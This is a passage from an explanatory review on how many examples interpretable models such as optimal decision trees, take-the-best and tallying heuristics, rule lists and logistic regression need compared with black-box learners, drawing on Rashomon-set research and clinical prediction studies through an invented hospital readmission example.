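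This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the number of groups still grows exponentially with depth. At depth ten it could exceed ten trillion. Van der Linden and colleagues found that their program, STreeD, took minutes at most to handle trees of depth four with about 250 yes-or-no features and 100,000 records, or 150 features and a million records. They consider trees beyond depth five hard to optimise, but few people would want to read a tree much larger than that.

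### Greedy and optimal trees on real data

Earlier comparisons of greedy and optimal trees reached conflicting conclusions. Bertsimas and Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than CART's, while others found CART more accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to whether researchers limited the depth of CART's trees.

They used 109 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, each with between 250 and 100,000 records and at most 50 features. They used thresholds to convert numerical features into yes-or-no features and gave both methods the same converted data. They tuned both methods, and for each dataset they trained on four fifths of the records and tested on the rest, five times.

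With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were on average 1.3 points more accurate on new records at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. A full search therefore mainly gives a smaller tree for the same accuracy.

The difference on real data is much smaller than in the XOR results, perhaps partly because unbalanced features usually give a greedy tree a useful first split. But even 1.5 points can matter. In the invented hospital example, the rule list led the boosted ensemble by 2.2 points with 200 records, and a greedy search could lose most of that lead. Van der Linden and colleagues did not include ensembles or neural networks, so their results show how much accuracy a poor search loses, but not whether readable trees need fewer examples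 than black boxes.

With enough data, greedy trees can match the accuracy of optimal trees, but they may have to be larger. In 1995 Murthy and Salzberg found that greedy trees became more accurate with more noise-free data, and Costa and Pedreira later suggested that enough data would therefore close the gap with optimal trees. Van der Linden and colleagues tested this with artificial data from random trees of depth three. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the optimal trees were more accurate. With more, both methods reached 100%, but CART, the greedy method, used 11 leaves where 8 were enough. When CART was limited to depth four, one level deeper than the true tree, its accuracy levelled off at 98% because more data made its early splits more consistent without correcting them.

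They saw a similar pattern on three large real datasets. On Electricity, with 10,000 training records, an optimal tree with 8 leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than 100. With still more data, CART became more accurate than the optimal tree of depth three, but its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes. The optimal tree could not improve much further because of its approximation error. The same thing happened on artificial data in which the true boundary was a weighted sum of features, which small trees approximate poorly.

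### Do optimal trees overfit?

In 1995 Dietterich argued against searching for the optimal tree, because the tree that fits a small sample best may do so by luck. A greedy program examines only a few of the possible trees, so it has fewer chances to find one that fits the noise. Researchers raised the same concern in 2023 and 2024.

The finite-class bound limits this danger but doesn't remove it. An optimal tree has the same guarantee as a greedy one of the same size. With few or noisy records, that guarantee is weak for both, and the greedy tree could do better in practice.

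Van der Linden and colleagues found that the concern is justified when tree size is not tuned. On small samples from the three large datasets, untuned optimal trees of depth three did worse on new records than CART trees with the same limit. To tune the size, the team divided the training records into five parts, trained trees of each size on four parts and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. They then used the size with the best average accuracy, so a sample too small or noisy to support eight leaves would produce a tree with perhaps three. After tuning, the optimal trees were consistently more accurate than CART trees at the same depth limit.

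They also added noise to the artificial data from random trees, either by disturbing the features or by flipping up to half of the labels. The tuned optimal trees were more accurate than CART's at every level of label noise, whether or not CART had a depth limit. Without a depth limit, CART's trees grew much larger as they fitted the wrong labels.

These artificial datasets had 1,000 training examples, far more than the hospital's 200 records. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) reports experiments with noisy labels and only 100 training examples. Optimal trees also predicted new cases well there, even when they fitted the training data better than the true tree did. However, these trees can split on curves that combine several features, which makes them harder to read. Together, the experiments suggest that a hospital should search thoroughly for the best tree and use held-out records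 to choose its size.

### Recovering a known rule

A rule can predict well without being the true rule. Researchers test whether a learner recovers the true rule by generating data from a known rule and comparing that rule with the one the learner returns.

A class of formulas that is hard to learn in the worst case, such as DNF, can still be manageable on a particular problem. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained a network of AND and OR units to tell from finished games of tic-tac-toe whether the player using crosses had won. The network recovered the rules of the game exactly, as a DNF formula with eight terms, one for each winning line. Another network with similar units but a weighted sum at the end spread the rules across its hidden layer, where they were difficult to recognise.

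The number of examples needed depends heavily on how the learner searches for a rule. *ANDRE* (2026) introduced a rule learner, also called ANDRE, and compared it with an earlier learner, DFORL, on three artificial rules.

| True rule | ANDRE first recovered it with | DFORL first recovered it with |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| Second | 100 examples | never, with up to 1,000 |
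| Third | 500 examples | never, with up to 2,000 |

On the second rule, with 1,000 examples, ANDRE classified 97% of new cases correctly and DFORL 72%. Both learners return readable rules, so readability cannot explain the difference.

A learner can also be accurate without recovering the true rule. Suppose the true rule is a DNF formula with four terms of three conditions each, the features are independent and balanced, and no two terms share a feature. One case in eight then meets any given term. A rule that leaves out one of the four terms is wrong only when a case meets that term and no other, which happens 8.4% of the time. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, tested a network that had learned from random logical formulas how to propose a rule for a new table. Keeping only the terms that best separated the two outcomes helped the network recover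 the exact formula on artificial data, but did not make it more accurate on real tables.

Learners also tend to simplify. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) generated sequences of events from sets of 20 rules. Its learner generally returned rules that matched true ones, but it often replaced a long list of conditions with a shorter one and sometimes missed a rule altogether. The shorter list may predict well enough, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which conditions matter.

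On real tables, researchers rarely know the true rule, but they can check whether a learner returns the same rule when it is run again. *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (2026) ran this check on a model similar to Phua's and found that its rules for real datasets changed with the random seed. The paper also reports an attempt to include Bayesian Rule Lists, an established method for learning short rule lists, but the search did not settle on an answer in any test run. A hospital in this position could have an accurate three-line rule but no good reason to think that its three conditions are the ones that cause readmissions.

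## Why simple rules can do well on small, noisy data

Psychologists who study decision-making have found that rules of thumb, or heuristics, sometimes predict better than methods that fit the data much more closely. They tested these rules on very small samples, so their results bear directly on how many examples a learner needs. Machine-learning researchers have separately argued that when data are noisy, there is often a simple model about as accurate as any complex one. That argument is mainly about whether such a model exists, and only indirectly about how many examples it takes to find it.

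### Take-the-best and tallying

Research on heuristics mostly concerns comparisons between two objects. Suppose a nurse has time to phone only one of two discharged patients and wants to call the one more likely to return to the hospital. The hospital has recorded four yes-or-no features of each patient, which psychologists call cues.

| Cue | Validity | Patient A | Patient B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
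| Two or more admissions last year | 80% | yes | yes | neither |
| Lives alone | 72% | yes | no | A |
| Over 80 | 65% | no | yes | B |
| Diabetes | 60% | no | yes | B |

A cue's validity is how often it picked the right patient in past pairs, counting only the pairs in which the two patients differed on it. (These figures are invented.)

Take-the-best checks the cues from highest to lowest validity and decides on the first one that differs between the patients. Both patients had several admissions, so it moves on to living alone and picks patient A. Tallying counts every cue equally and picks patient B, who leads by two cues to one.

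Take-the-best is in effect a rule list for comparisons, and tallying is a points score in which every cue is worth one point. With k cues, tallying has to learn only the direction of each cue, so it has 2^k possible hypotheses. Take-the-best also has to learn the order of the cues, so it has 2^k·k!. With ten cues, that is 1,024 hypotheses for tallying and 3.7 billion for take-the-best. For ε and δ of 0.05 and no noise, the finite-class bound is 199 examples for tallying and 501 for take-the-best.

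*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews the evidence that such rules can predict well. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared them with multiple regression on 20 problems, such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the training data best, but on average both heuristics predicted new cases more accurately. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton call this a less-is-more effect, meaning that beyond some point more information or computation lowers accuracy.

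Regression is fairly readable, so these results do not involve a black box. Chater and colleagues did include one in 2003, when they tested take-the-best against a neural network and other flexible methods on the question of which of two German cities is larger. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when trained on up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind with more. However, the test cities included the training cities, which favoured methods that had memorised them. When Brighton tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better at every sample size than logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method and two decision-tree programs.

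### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting a learner's expected squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose we train the learner on every possible sample of a given size and average its predictions. Bias is the difference between this average and the truth, and variance measures how widely the predictions from single samples scatter around the average. Bias corresponds roughly to approximation error and variance to estimation error, and they trade off in the same way.

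Suppose ten independent, normally distributed features each have variance 1. Five have a true weight of 0.2 and five a true weight of 0.4. A rule that gives every feature a weight of 0.3 is off by 0.1 on each, so its squared bias is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. Its variance is zero because its weights don't depend on the data. Linear regression has no bias, but its variance with n records is 10σ²/(n − 11), where σ² is the variance of the noise.

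| Records | Equal weights | Regression, noise variance 1 | Regression, noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 411 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Regression does better than equal weights after 111 records when the noise variance is 1, and after 411 when it is 4. A hospital with 200 records should therefore estimate the weights if the variance is 1 and keep them equal if it is 4.

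These figures fit Einhorn and Hogarth's 1975 empirical finding that tallying did well when a linear model could explain at most half of the variation, there were at most ten records per feature, and the features were correlated. In the example, with a noise variance of 1, the features explain exactly half of the variation, and the two methods tie at about 11 records per feature.

In an extreme case, a rule can do without data. Some investors split their money equally between all the available funds. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study that compared this rule with 14 methods that used ten years of stock data to calculate the best split. The equal split ranked first of the 15 on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another.

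But one method can have lower variance than another without having fewer hypotheses. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a greedy version that recalculates the validities after choosing each cue, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. Both versions can produce any cue order, so they have the same hypothesis class. The greedy version usually fits the training data better, but its later choices depend on very few pairs. If the first cue decides 12 of 20 training pairs, only eight are left for choosing the second.

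Take-the-best had lower error than the other version when every cue was as strongly correlated with the outcome as possible. It had higher error when the cues were uncorrelated and each weight was larger than the sum of all later weights, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. In that case take-the-best had no bias, because later cues could never outweigh an earlier one, but it had higher variance. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in error in both cases.

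### Learning from a handful of pairs

Any rule that learns the direction of its cues must sometimes get one wrong. In 2015, Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, calculated how much this costs. Suppose a cue picks the right patient with probability p, and the learner decides its direction by majority vote over a few training pairs. If the learner gets the direction right with probability e, its accuracy on a new pair is

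p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e)

After one training pair, e equals p. For two cues of different quality, the formula gives:

| Training pairs | Accuracy with a 70% cue | Accuracy with a 90% cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 82% |
| 3 | 61% | 88% |
| 5 | 63% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 90% |

Even for the least favourable p, a single pair is enough to reach 83% of the cue's maximum accuracy. The most useful cues are also the quickest to learn. These figures assume that the pairs are independent and that both the cue and the outcome differ within each pair.

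Şimşek and Buckmann then tested the heuristics on 63 real datasets from fields such as medicine, sport and ecology, with between 13 and 601 objects each. Their rivals were logistic regression and CART. When each method trained on half of the objects and predicted comparisons among the other half, the average accuracies were close:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
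| CART | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Greedy version of take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

They also measured learning curves by adding one training pair at a time without reusing any object. With very few pairs, tallying was generally the most accurate method by a substantial margin. It therefore needed the fewest examples to reach a modest accuracy, even though it was the least accurate method when half of the objects were available for training. The averages are most reliable at the smallest training sizes, because 57 datasets had enough objects for ten pairs but only 24 had enough for 30.

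This is good evidence that a very crude rule can learn fastest from tiny samples. However, logistic regression and a pruned tree are readable too, and Şimşek and Buckmann did not test a boosted ensemble or a neural network. They also ran logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, and dropped the weakest cues when there were fewer pairs than cues. A penalised version might have trailed by less on the smallest samples.

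The experiment also confirmed that fitting the training data more closely can make predictions worse. On 35 datasets, take-the-best did better than its greedy version at some training sizes and never did worse. The reverse was true on only four. The two methods did not differ on 22 datasets, and on the remaining two, each did better at some training sizes. This seems to conflict with van der Linden and colleagues' finding that optimal trees predict better than greedy ones, but their trees had at least 250 records, and they used held-out data to limit tree size. The greedy cue order had neither safeguard.

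### Heuristics as extreme priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love accepted that heuristics can beat regression but denied that ignoring information is ever the best policy. They worked with Bayesian learners, which start with a prior (a distribution describing which weights are plausible before any data arrive) and update it with the training examples.

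They obtained tallying as a limiting case of such a learner:

1. The learner knows each cue's direction in advance. For instance, a higher league position can only make a football team more likely to win.
2. Its prior for each weight is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, where η is the standard deviation of the full curve. A smaller η is a stronger prior, because it takes more data to justify a large weight.
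3. As η approaches zero, the data have less and less influence, and each weight approaches the average of its prior, which is η·√(2/π), or about 0.8η.
4. All the weights are then tiny but equal. A comparison depends only on which object has the higher total, so the size of the weights does not matter and the learner makes the same choices as tallying.

With a very large η, the learner behaves like ordinary regression with the directions fixed. At intermediate values of η, it estimates different weights from the data but pulls them towards each other.

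Parpart and colleagues ran this learner on the 20 datasets from 1999, with 10, 20 or 115 training comparisons and 1,000 random splits for each. An intermediate prior gave the highest accuracy on all 20 datasets at every sample size. Ordinary regression also beat tallying at every size, because it no longer had to learn the cue directions. This suggests that much of tallying's usual advantage comes from regression giving some cues the wrong sign when data are scarce. A nurse who knows that living alone raises the risk could fix that cue's sign, which would remove part of regression's disadvantage while keeping its weights.

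They then built a second learner that also learns the directions from the data. At one end of its range it matches ordinary regression, and at the other either tallying or take-the-best, depending on how it combines its outputs. With 10 and 20 training comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression on 11 of the 20 datasets and take-the-best beat it on 18. But priors between these two ends again did best. On house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 comparisons and lost to it with 100.

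These experiments slightly overstate how well the intermediate priors perform. Parpart and colleagues tried about 20 prior strengths and chose the best one using the test results, whereas a hospital with ten comparisons could hardly tune the strength. But the best strength for each dataset was roughly the same at all three sample sizes, so a hospital might be able to use a setting from a similar problem.

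The two groups also disagree about why heuristics work. Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that the world need not be as simple as the rule, since take-the-best ignores correlations between cues but still does well when they exist. Parpart and colleagues reply that heuristics succeed because their strong priors approximate the real structure of the data. The example with ten weights shows how both views can be partly right. Equal weights were wrong for every feature but close enough to win until there were 111 records. If half of the true weights had been negative, the same rule would have done badly at any sample size.

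These results support both the penalties that Wilson recommends and the view that only fit matters. The best learner used every cue and a moderate preference for equal weights, and that preference helped because it suited the data. The best learner was still a linear score, so it was not clearly less readable, but its points would be harder to add up mentally.

### Rashomon sets

Heuristics researchers study when a particular simple rule predicts well, while other researchers study how many models in a large class do. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

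The Rashomon set contains every hypothesis in a class whose empirical risk is within θ of the lowest achieved. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class in this set. Suppose the hospital's best three-rule list makes 40 errors on the 200 records and θ is 0.05. The set then contains every list with at most 50 errors. If 160,000 of the 16 million lists qualify, the ratio is 1%.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that a large set of near-best models probably contains a simple one. Its easiest case treats the simple models as a random selection from a complex class. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are near-best, a random selection of 526 has only a 0.5% chance of including none of them. If 0.1% are near-best, the selection must contain about 5,200 models to keep that chance at 0.5%.

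The hospital could then search only the 526 models. With noisy labels and ε and δ of 0.05, this lowers the finite-class bound from about 12,200 examples to about 8,000. So when many models are good, a learner can need fewer examples, but here the reduction is only a third, and the hospital has to accept a near-best model.

People don't choose short rule lists at random, so Semenova and colleagues prove a second result. It assumes that every near-best complex model has a simple model close to it, and that the loss changes smoothly between similar models. Under these assumptions, a large enough Rashomon set contains several simple models. But if the simple models are all in one part of the class, the set may contain none of them. The first result has a different weakness, which is that it depends on which models have nearly the lowest true risk, and the hospital cannot check this from its records.

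"On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models" compares logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 datasets. It estimates the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one, by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data. Wherever the ratio was large, all five methods had similar accuracy, within about five percentage points, and did about as well on new data as on the training data. The methods sometimes had similar accuracy when the ratio was small too, so similar accuracy does not show that the ratio is large.

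Even the largest ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, or one tree in 10³⁹. They are this small largely because there are so many ways to label the leaves. A tree with 128 leaves has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible labellings, so if only one labelling worked for each arrangement of splits, the ratio would be tiny even if every arrangement could give a good tree. The ratios can be used to rank datasets, but they are far too small for the argument from random selection to apply directly.

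If a boosted ensemble and a logistic regression are about equally accurate, the Rashomon set may be large, and the slow search for the best short rule is more likely to be worthwhile. This shows that a readable model may match a black box on a given dataset, but not that it would need fewer examples to do so. A five-point margin is also wider than the gaps that usually matter when choosing between learners.

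### How noise favours simpler models

Large Rashomon sets seem to be common in data about people. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise is a main cause, and they describe four steps that lead from noisy labels to simple models.

**Noise makes measured errors less reliable.** Suppose a rule has a risk of 10% and we flip each label with probability 20%. Its risk rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its loss on one record, risk × (1 − risk), rises from 0.09 to 0.19. With 200 records, the typical error in its measured risk grows from 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

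**Noisier data leads to overfitting.** Semenova and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between empirical and true risk that grows with the variance of the loss.

When analysts see in cross-validation that a model does worse on held-out records, they choose a simpler class of model. In tests on four datasets, the best tree depth for CART fell as researchers added label noise.

**Simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios.** Allowing trees one more level adds many more bad trees than good ones. The ratio fell as the class became more complex on all 19 datasets tested, and the team proved that this happens for trees under some assumptions about the features and leaves.

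*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes a consequence of the third step, which is that an analyst with noisy labels has to simplify to avoid fitting the noise, even if a complicated process generated the data. This is the same bias-variance trade-off that favours tallying, so the need to simplify shrinks as the number of records grows.

The third step also applies to black boxes. When Semenova and colleagues added noise, cross-validation selected fewer trees for a boosted ensemble too. A well-tuned black box can therefore adjust to noise in much the same way, so the experiment does not show that interpretable learners need fewer examples than black boxes when data are noisy.

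Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the near-best trees of depth four, averaging over 25 random draws at each noise level. The count generally rose with noise. Datasets that were already hard to predict, such as the COMPAS data on reoffending, had more near-best trees before any labels were flipped.

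If each label flips with probability ρ, a risk of r becomes r(1 − 2ρ) + ρ, so the difference between any two risks is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. For example, if one rule has a risk of 10% and a simpler one has a risk of 15%, flipping 20% of labels raises these to 26% and 29%. The gap falls from five points to three, so with θ at 0.04 the simpler rule enters the Rashomon set. Telling the two rules apart on the same records also takes nearly three times as many examples, because the number needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

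How many more errors the simpler rule makes at the hospital depends on where the noise comes from. If patients return to hospital partly by chance, future outcomes will be just as noisy, and the simpler rule will make only three more errors per 100 patients. But if clerks recorded some past outcomes wrongly, the simpler rule still makes five more errors per 100 patients when judged against what actually happens, even though the difference in the records is only three. Both kinds of noise are probably common. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy.

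They acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets better than theory does. Their conclusion nevertheless calls it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in high-stakes decisions. That goes further than their experiments, which mostly compare trees with other trees. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states the claim more carefully, saying that simpler models need not be less accurate if there is enough noise and the simpler class can represent the models in the complex class sufficiently well. It adds that the effect may be weaker on problems without noise. The second condition concerns approximation error, and noise does not guarantee that it holds. On the XOR rule, for example, flipping some labels would shrink a four-leaf tree's advantage over a points score but not eliminate it.

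### Using near-best models to choose examples

Recent work uses Rashomon sets to reduce the number of labels needed. In active learning, the program chooses which cases people should label next. A common method is to train a committee of models and have people label the case on which the models' predictions differ most. A hospital might do this if it had to phone families to find out whether patients returned.

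*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) proposes using the near-best models as the committee. These models all fit the existing labels well, so their disagreements should point to cases the labels don't settle. The paper argues that this helps when labels are noisy, but leaves open whether anyone can prove that it speeds up learning.

*REALITrees* (2026) tests a similar method on artificial data with 20 yes-or-no features, of which only two matter. A random forest makes a poor committee here because each tree is trained on a random part of the data and may miss both relevant features by chance. An exhaustive search for near-best trees isolated the two features more efficiently. The advantage comes from searching thoroughly for small trees when the target depends on few features, which is also the case where the theory predicts the largest savings. Noise makes the method harder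 to use. As more labels are wrong, more trees become near-best, and some of their disagreements reflect label errors instead of real gaps in the data.

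## Learning curves on tables for models trained from scratch

The experiments on rules of thumb used small datasets and hardly any black boxes. Other researchers have trained several learners on increasingly large samples from larger tables. All of these learners started from scratch, meaning none had first trained on other tables.

### Logistic regression against trees

Viering and Loog describe a comparison that Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) ran on 36 datasets in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*. The largest had 1.2 million training records. For each dataset, they began with about five examples per parameter of the logistic regression and raised the number step by step. They repeated this ten times, giving tree induction and logistic regression the same training and test records.

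| Result | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Trees better at every size | 9 |
| Logistic regression better at every size | 5 |
| Trees ahead only with more data | 11 |
| Logistic regression ahead only with more data | 4 |
| No clear winner | 6 |
| Depends on how performance is measured | 1 |

The usual summary, that logistic regression is more accurate on small samples and trees are more accurate on large ones, therefore fits 11 of the 15 crossings. The crossing points also vary widely. On Adult, a census dataset, trees became more accurate at around 10,000 examples, while on a dataset of patents they needed more than 100,000.

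Because the curves cross so often, a researcher could make either method come out ahead by choosing the dataset sizes. Perlich and colleagues calculated that trees win on accuracy on 22 of the 36 datasets and lose on one if the sizes are chosen to favour them, but win on 8 and lose on 14 if the sizes are chosen to favour logistic regression. An earlier comparison by Lim, Loh and Shih found logistic regression more accurate on average, but its training sets averaged only 900 records.

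Noise mattered as well as size. Perlich and colleagues estimated how predictable a dataset's outcomes were from the highest area under the ROC curve (AUC) that any method reached on it. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who returns than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Among datasets where the best AUC was at least 0.85, trees were more accurate at the largest training size on all but two, excluding three datasets that were easy for every method. Where the best AUC was 0.8 or less, the methods differed clearly on ten datasets. Logistic regression was more accurate on six of these and trees on two, where the trees were still improving when the data ran out. Perlich and colleagues attribute logistic regression's advantage to the tree program searching through so many splits that it fits noise as if it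 were a pattern. This is consistent with Semenova and colleagues' argument that noise favours simpler models, although the simpler model here was a linear score, not a tree.

Neither method produced short models, though. The tree models were single unpruned trees or averages of ten unpruned trees, and the logistic regression used every feature, up to 180 of them. So the crossings show that a linear model often needs fewer examples than a large tree, but they don't show that a readable model needs fewer than a black box.

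Some of the preliminary tests address that question more directly. Pruning, which cuts back branches that seem to fit noise, made single trees more accurate on ten datasets and less accurate on one, usually by a small amount. An average of ten unpruned trees, which is much harder to read, was more accurate than the single pruned tree on ten datasets and less accurate on five.

Perlich and colleagues also tested whether logistic regression improves when a program first selects a few features. On small training sets, the best selection method based on significance tests helped on five datasets, hurt on three and made no clear difference on 28. On large training sets, it made no difference on any of them. Another method, which penalises each extra feature, helped more often, mainly on small samples. Selecting features therefore saved examples on some datasets, but much less reliably than the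 theory for sparse targets might suggest, perhaps because most of these datasets had fewer than 100 parameters.

In one test, on California house prices, Perlich and colleagues combined the two methods by giving the tree program the logistic regression's predicted probability as an extra feature. The combination roughly matched the better method at each sample size and beat both near where their learning curves crossed.

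### Events per variable

Clinical researchers often measure sample size in events per variable, which is the number of records with the rarer of the two outcomes divided by the number of features they consider using. If 30 of the hospital's 200 patients returned and it considers ten features, it has three events per variable. Van Smeden, Moons and colleagues note in *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* that developers of logistic regression models often aim for at least ten. The hospital would need about 667 records to reach that.

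van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, asked how many events per variable five methods need. They used records of 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury, with 7 to 12 features each. The experiment had four steps:

1. They copied each set of patients 6 to 20 times to make a large artificial one.
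2. They fitted logistic regression, CART, a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest to all of it.
3. They used each fitted model in turn to generate new outcomes, so that every method had one target that suited it.
4. They trained all five methods on growing samples, 100 times per size, and tested them on the half of the records that they had set aside.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues measured how many events per variable each method needed before its AUC on the training records exceeded its AUC on the test records by less than 0.01. Logistic regression usually needed about 20 to 50. The random forest, neural network and support vector machine often still had a larger gap with more than 200. They concluded that such methods may need over ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression.

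That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so the gap stays large even when the forest predicts new cases well. The forests' AUC on the test records was similar to that of logistic regression. The gap measures how much a model's performance on its training data overstates its performance on new cases, not how many examples the model needs to reach a given accuracy.

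The small gap for CART is misleading in the opposite way. CART stopped improving early because it had learned very little. On the patients with minor head injury, it needed only 11 to 17 events per variable on three of the targets, while logistic regression needed 14 to 28. But when logistic regression generated the outcomes, CART's AUC with all the training data was 0.56, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression.

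The outcome's rarity may explain part of this failure. Only 7.6% of these patients had an abnormal scan, and van der Ploeg and colleagues ran the methods on default settings as far as possible. When they raised the share of abnormal scans to 50%, the curves looked much more like those for the cancer patients, where CART trailed logistic regression by at most 0.07. Even for the cancer patients, CART was less accurate than logistic regression, the other readable method, unless a CART tree had generated the outcomes.

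### Boosted ensembles on simulated heart patients

A better test measures how close each method's predictions come to the true risks. *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques* (Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues, 2025) did this with British records of 217,216 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. About 6.3% of them died in hospital. As in the 2014 study, fitted models generated new outcomes, so the researchers knew each simulated patient's true risk. They measured the average difference between predicted and true risk and repeated each test 1,000 times.

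They started from a published formula for logistic regression, where p is the share of patients with the event, k is the number of parameters for the candidate features, and E is the average error that the researchers will accept:

ln n = (−0.508 + 0.259·ln p + 0.504·ln k − ln E) / 0.544

With p = 0.063, k = 10 and E = 0.02, this gives 1,182 patients. For the invented hospital, with 200 records, ten features and 15% of patients returning, the formula implies an average error of about 6.6 percentage points. The required number of patients grows almost in proportion to k, the number of candidate features, so halving k nearly halves it. Ng's bound for sparse targets under L1 regularisation grows much more slowly with the number of features.

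The table shows the median error, in percentage points, for logistic regression and a boosted ensemble on three kinds of target. In the third kind, every pair of features could interact, and neither method could represent the target exactly.

| Patients | Linear target: regression / boosting | Boosted target: regression / boosting | Target with interactions: regression / boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
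| 1,182 | 1.56 / 2.81 | 2.38 / 2.37 | 2.83 / 3.06 |
| 4,225 | 0.80 / 2.06 | 1.93 / 1.49 | 2.46 / 2.46 |
| 15,105 | 0.41 / 1.76 | 1.79 / 1.01 | 2.35 / 2.15 |

On the third target, the learning curves cross as the theory predicts, with a tie at 4,225 patients. On the boosted target, logistic regression matched the ensemble at 1,182 patients, even though another boosted ensemble had generated the outcomes. With only about 75 deaths in the sample, the ensemble could not yet learn the extra detail it could represent.

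The table also shows how many examples each method needed to reach a given error. To get within two points of the true risk on the linear target, logistic regression needed fewer than 1,182 patients and boosting needed between 4,225 and 8,138. On the boosted target, boosting needed between 1,182 and 2,005, and logistic regression needed between 2,005 and 4,225. Boosting got within 1.5 points on the boosted target with about 4,200 patients, while logistic regression was still not that close with 15,105.

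Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues then used data from 54,081 patients with heart failure, for whom some features have curved effects on risk. When the true effects were curved, with 2,922 patients, the error was 4.29 points for a plain linear score, 3.57 for boosting, and 2.79 for a logistic regression that fits a smooth curve to each continuous feature. This additive model is still fairly readable, because its user can plot each feature's contribution separately. At that sample size, it had the lowest error on three of the four targets, including the two that averages of many trees had generated. Boosting did better on the fourth, the target that boosting had generated.

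These results support the view that only the fit between a model's assumptions and the target matters. At the same sample size, two readable models with slightly different assumptions differed by 1.5 points, and the black-box model fell between them.

The simulation probably makes boosting look slightly better on small samples than it would be in practice, because Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues chose boosting's settings by testing them on ten simulated datasets, whereas a hospital has only one. They also did not test rule lists or individual small trees.

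### Comparisons from published clinical studies

Simulations can favour whichever method resembles the model that generated the data. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) instead collected comparisons of machine learning with logistic regression from 71 clinical studies published in 2016 and 2017. The median study had 1,250 patients and eight events per variable. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two methods had the same AUC on average. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by an amount equivalent to raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.81.

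A common source of bias was testing a model on records that had helped to choose its features or settings. This reuse helps flexible methods most, because they have more settings to adjust. The biased comparisons are therefore weak evidence that machine learning has a real advantage, although *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, a debate article, suggests that their result may reflect one.

Other objections to the review are stronger. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the review compared models only on AUC, which depends on how a model ranks patients and not on whether its predicted risks are correct. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged. The review also did not examine whether sample size or tuning explained the differences between studies, and more than half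 of the studies did not clearly report how they tuned their models.

The average is also imprecise. At an AUC of 0.75, its 95% confidence interval includes differences of about three points in either direction, more than the two points that separated the rule list from the ensemble in the invented hospital example.

Christodoulou and colleagues counted single classification trees as machine learning, which is the main problem with using their review to compare readable models with black boxes. Trees were the most common method in that group and did worse than the others. Without them, the machine learning average would have been higher, so the review may obscure a small advantage for black boxes over logistic regression. The review also suggests that trees are less accurate than linear scores at the sample sizes clinical researchers usually have.

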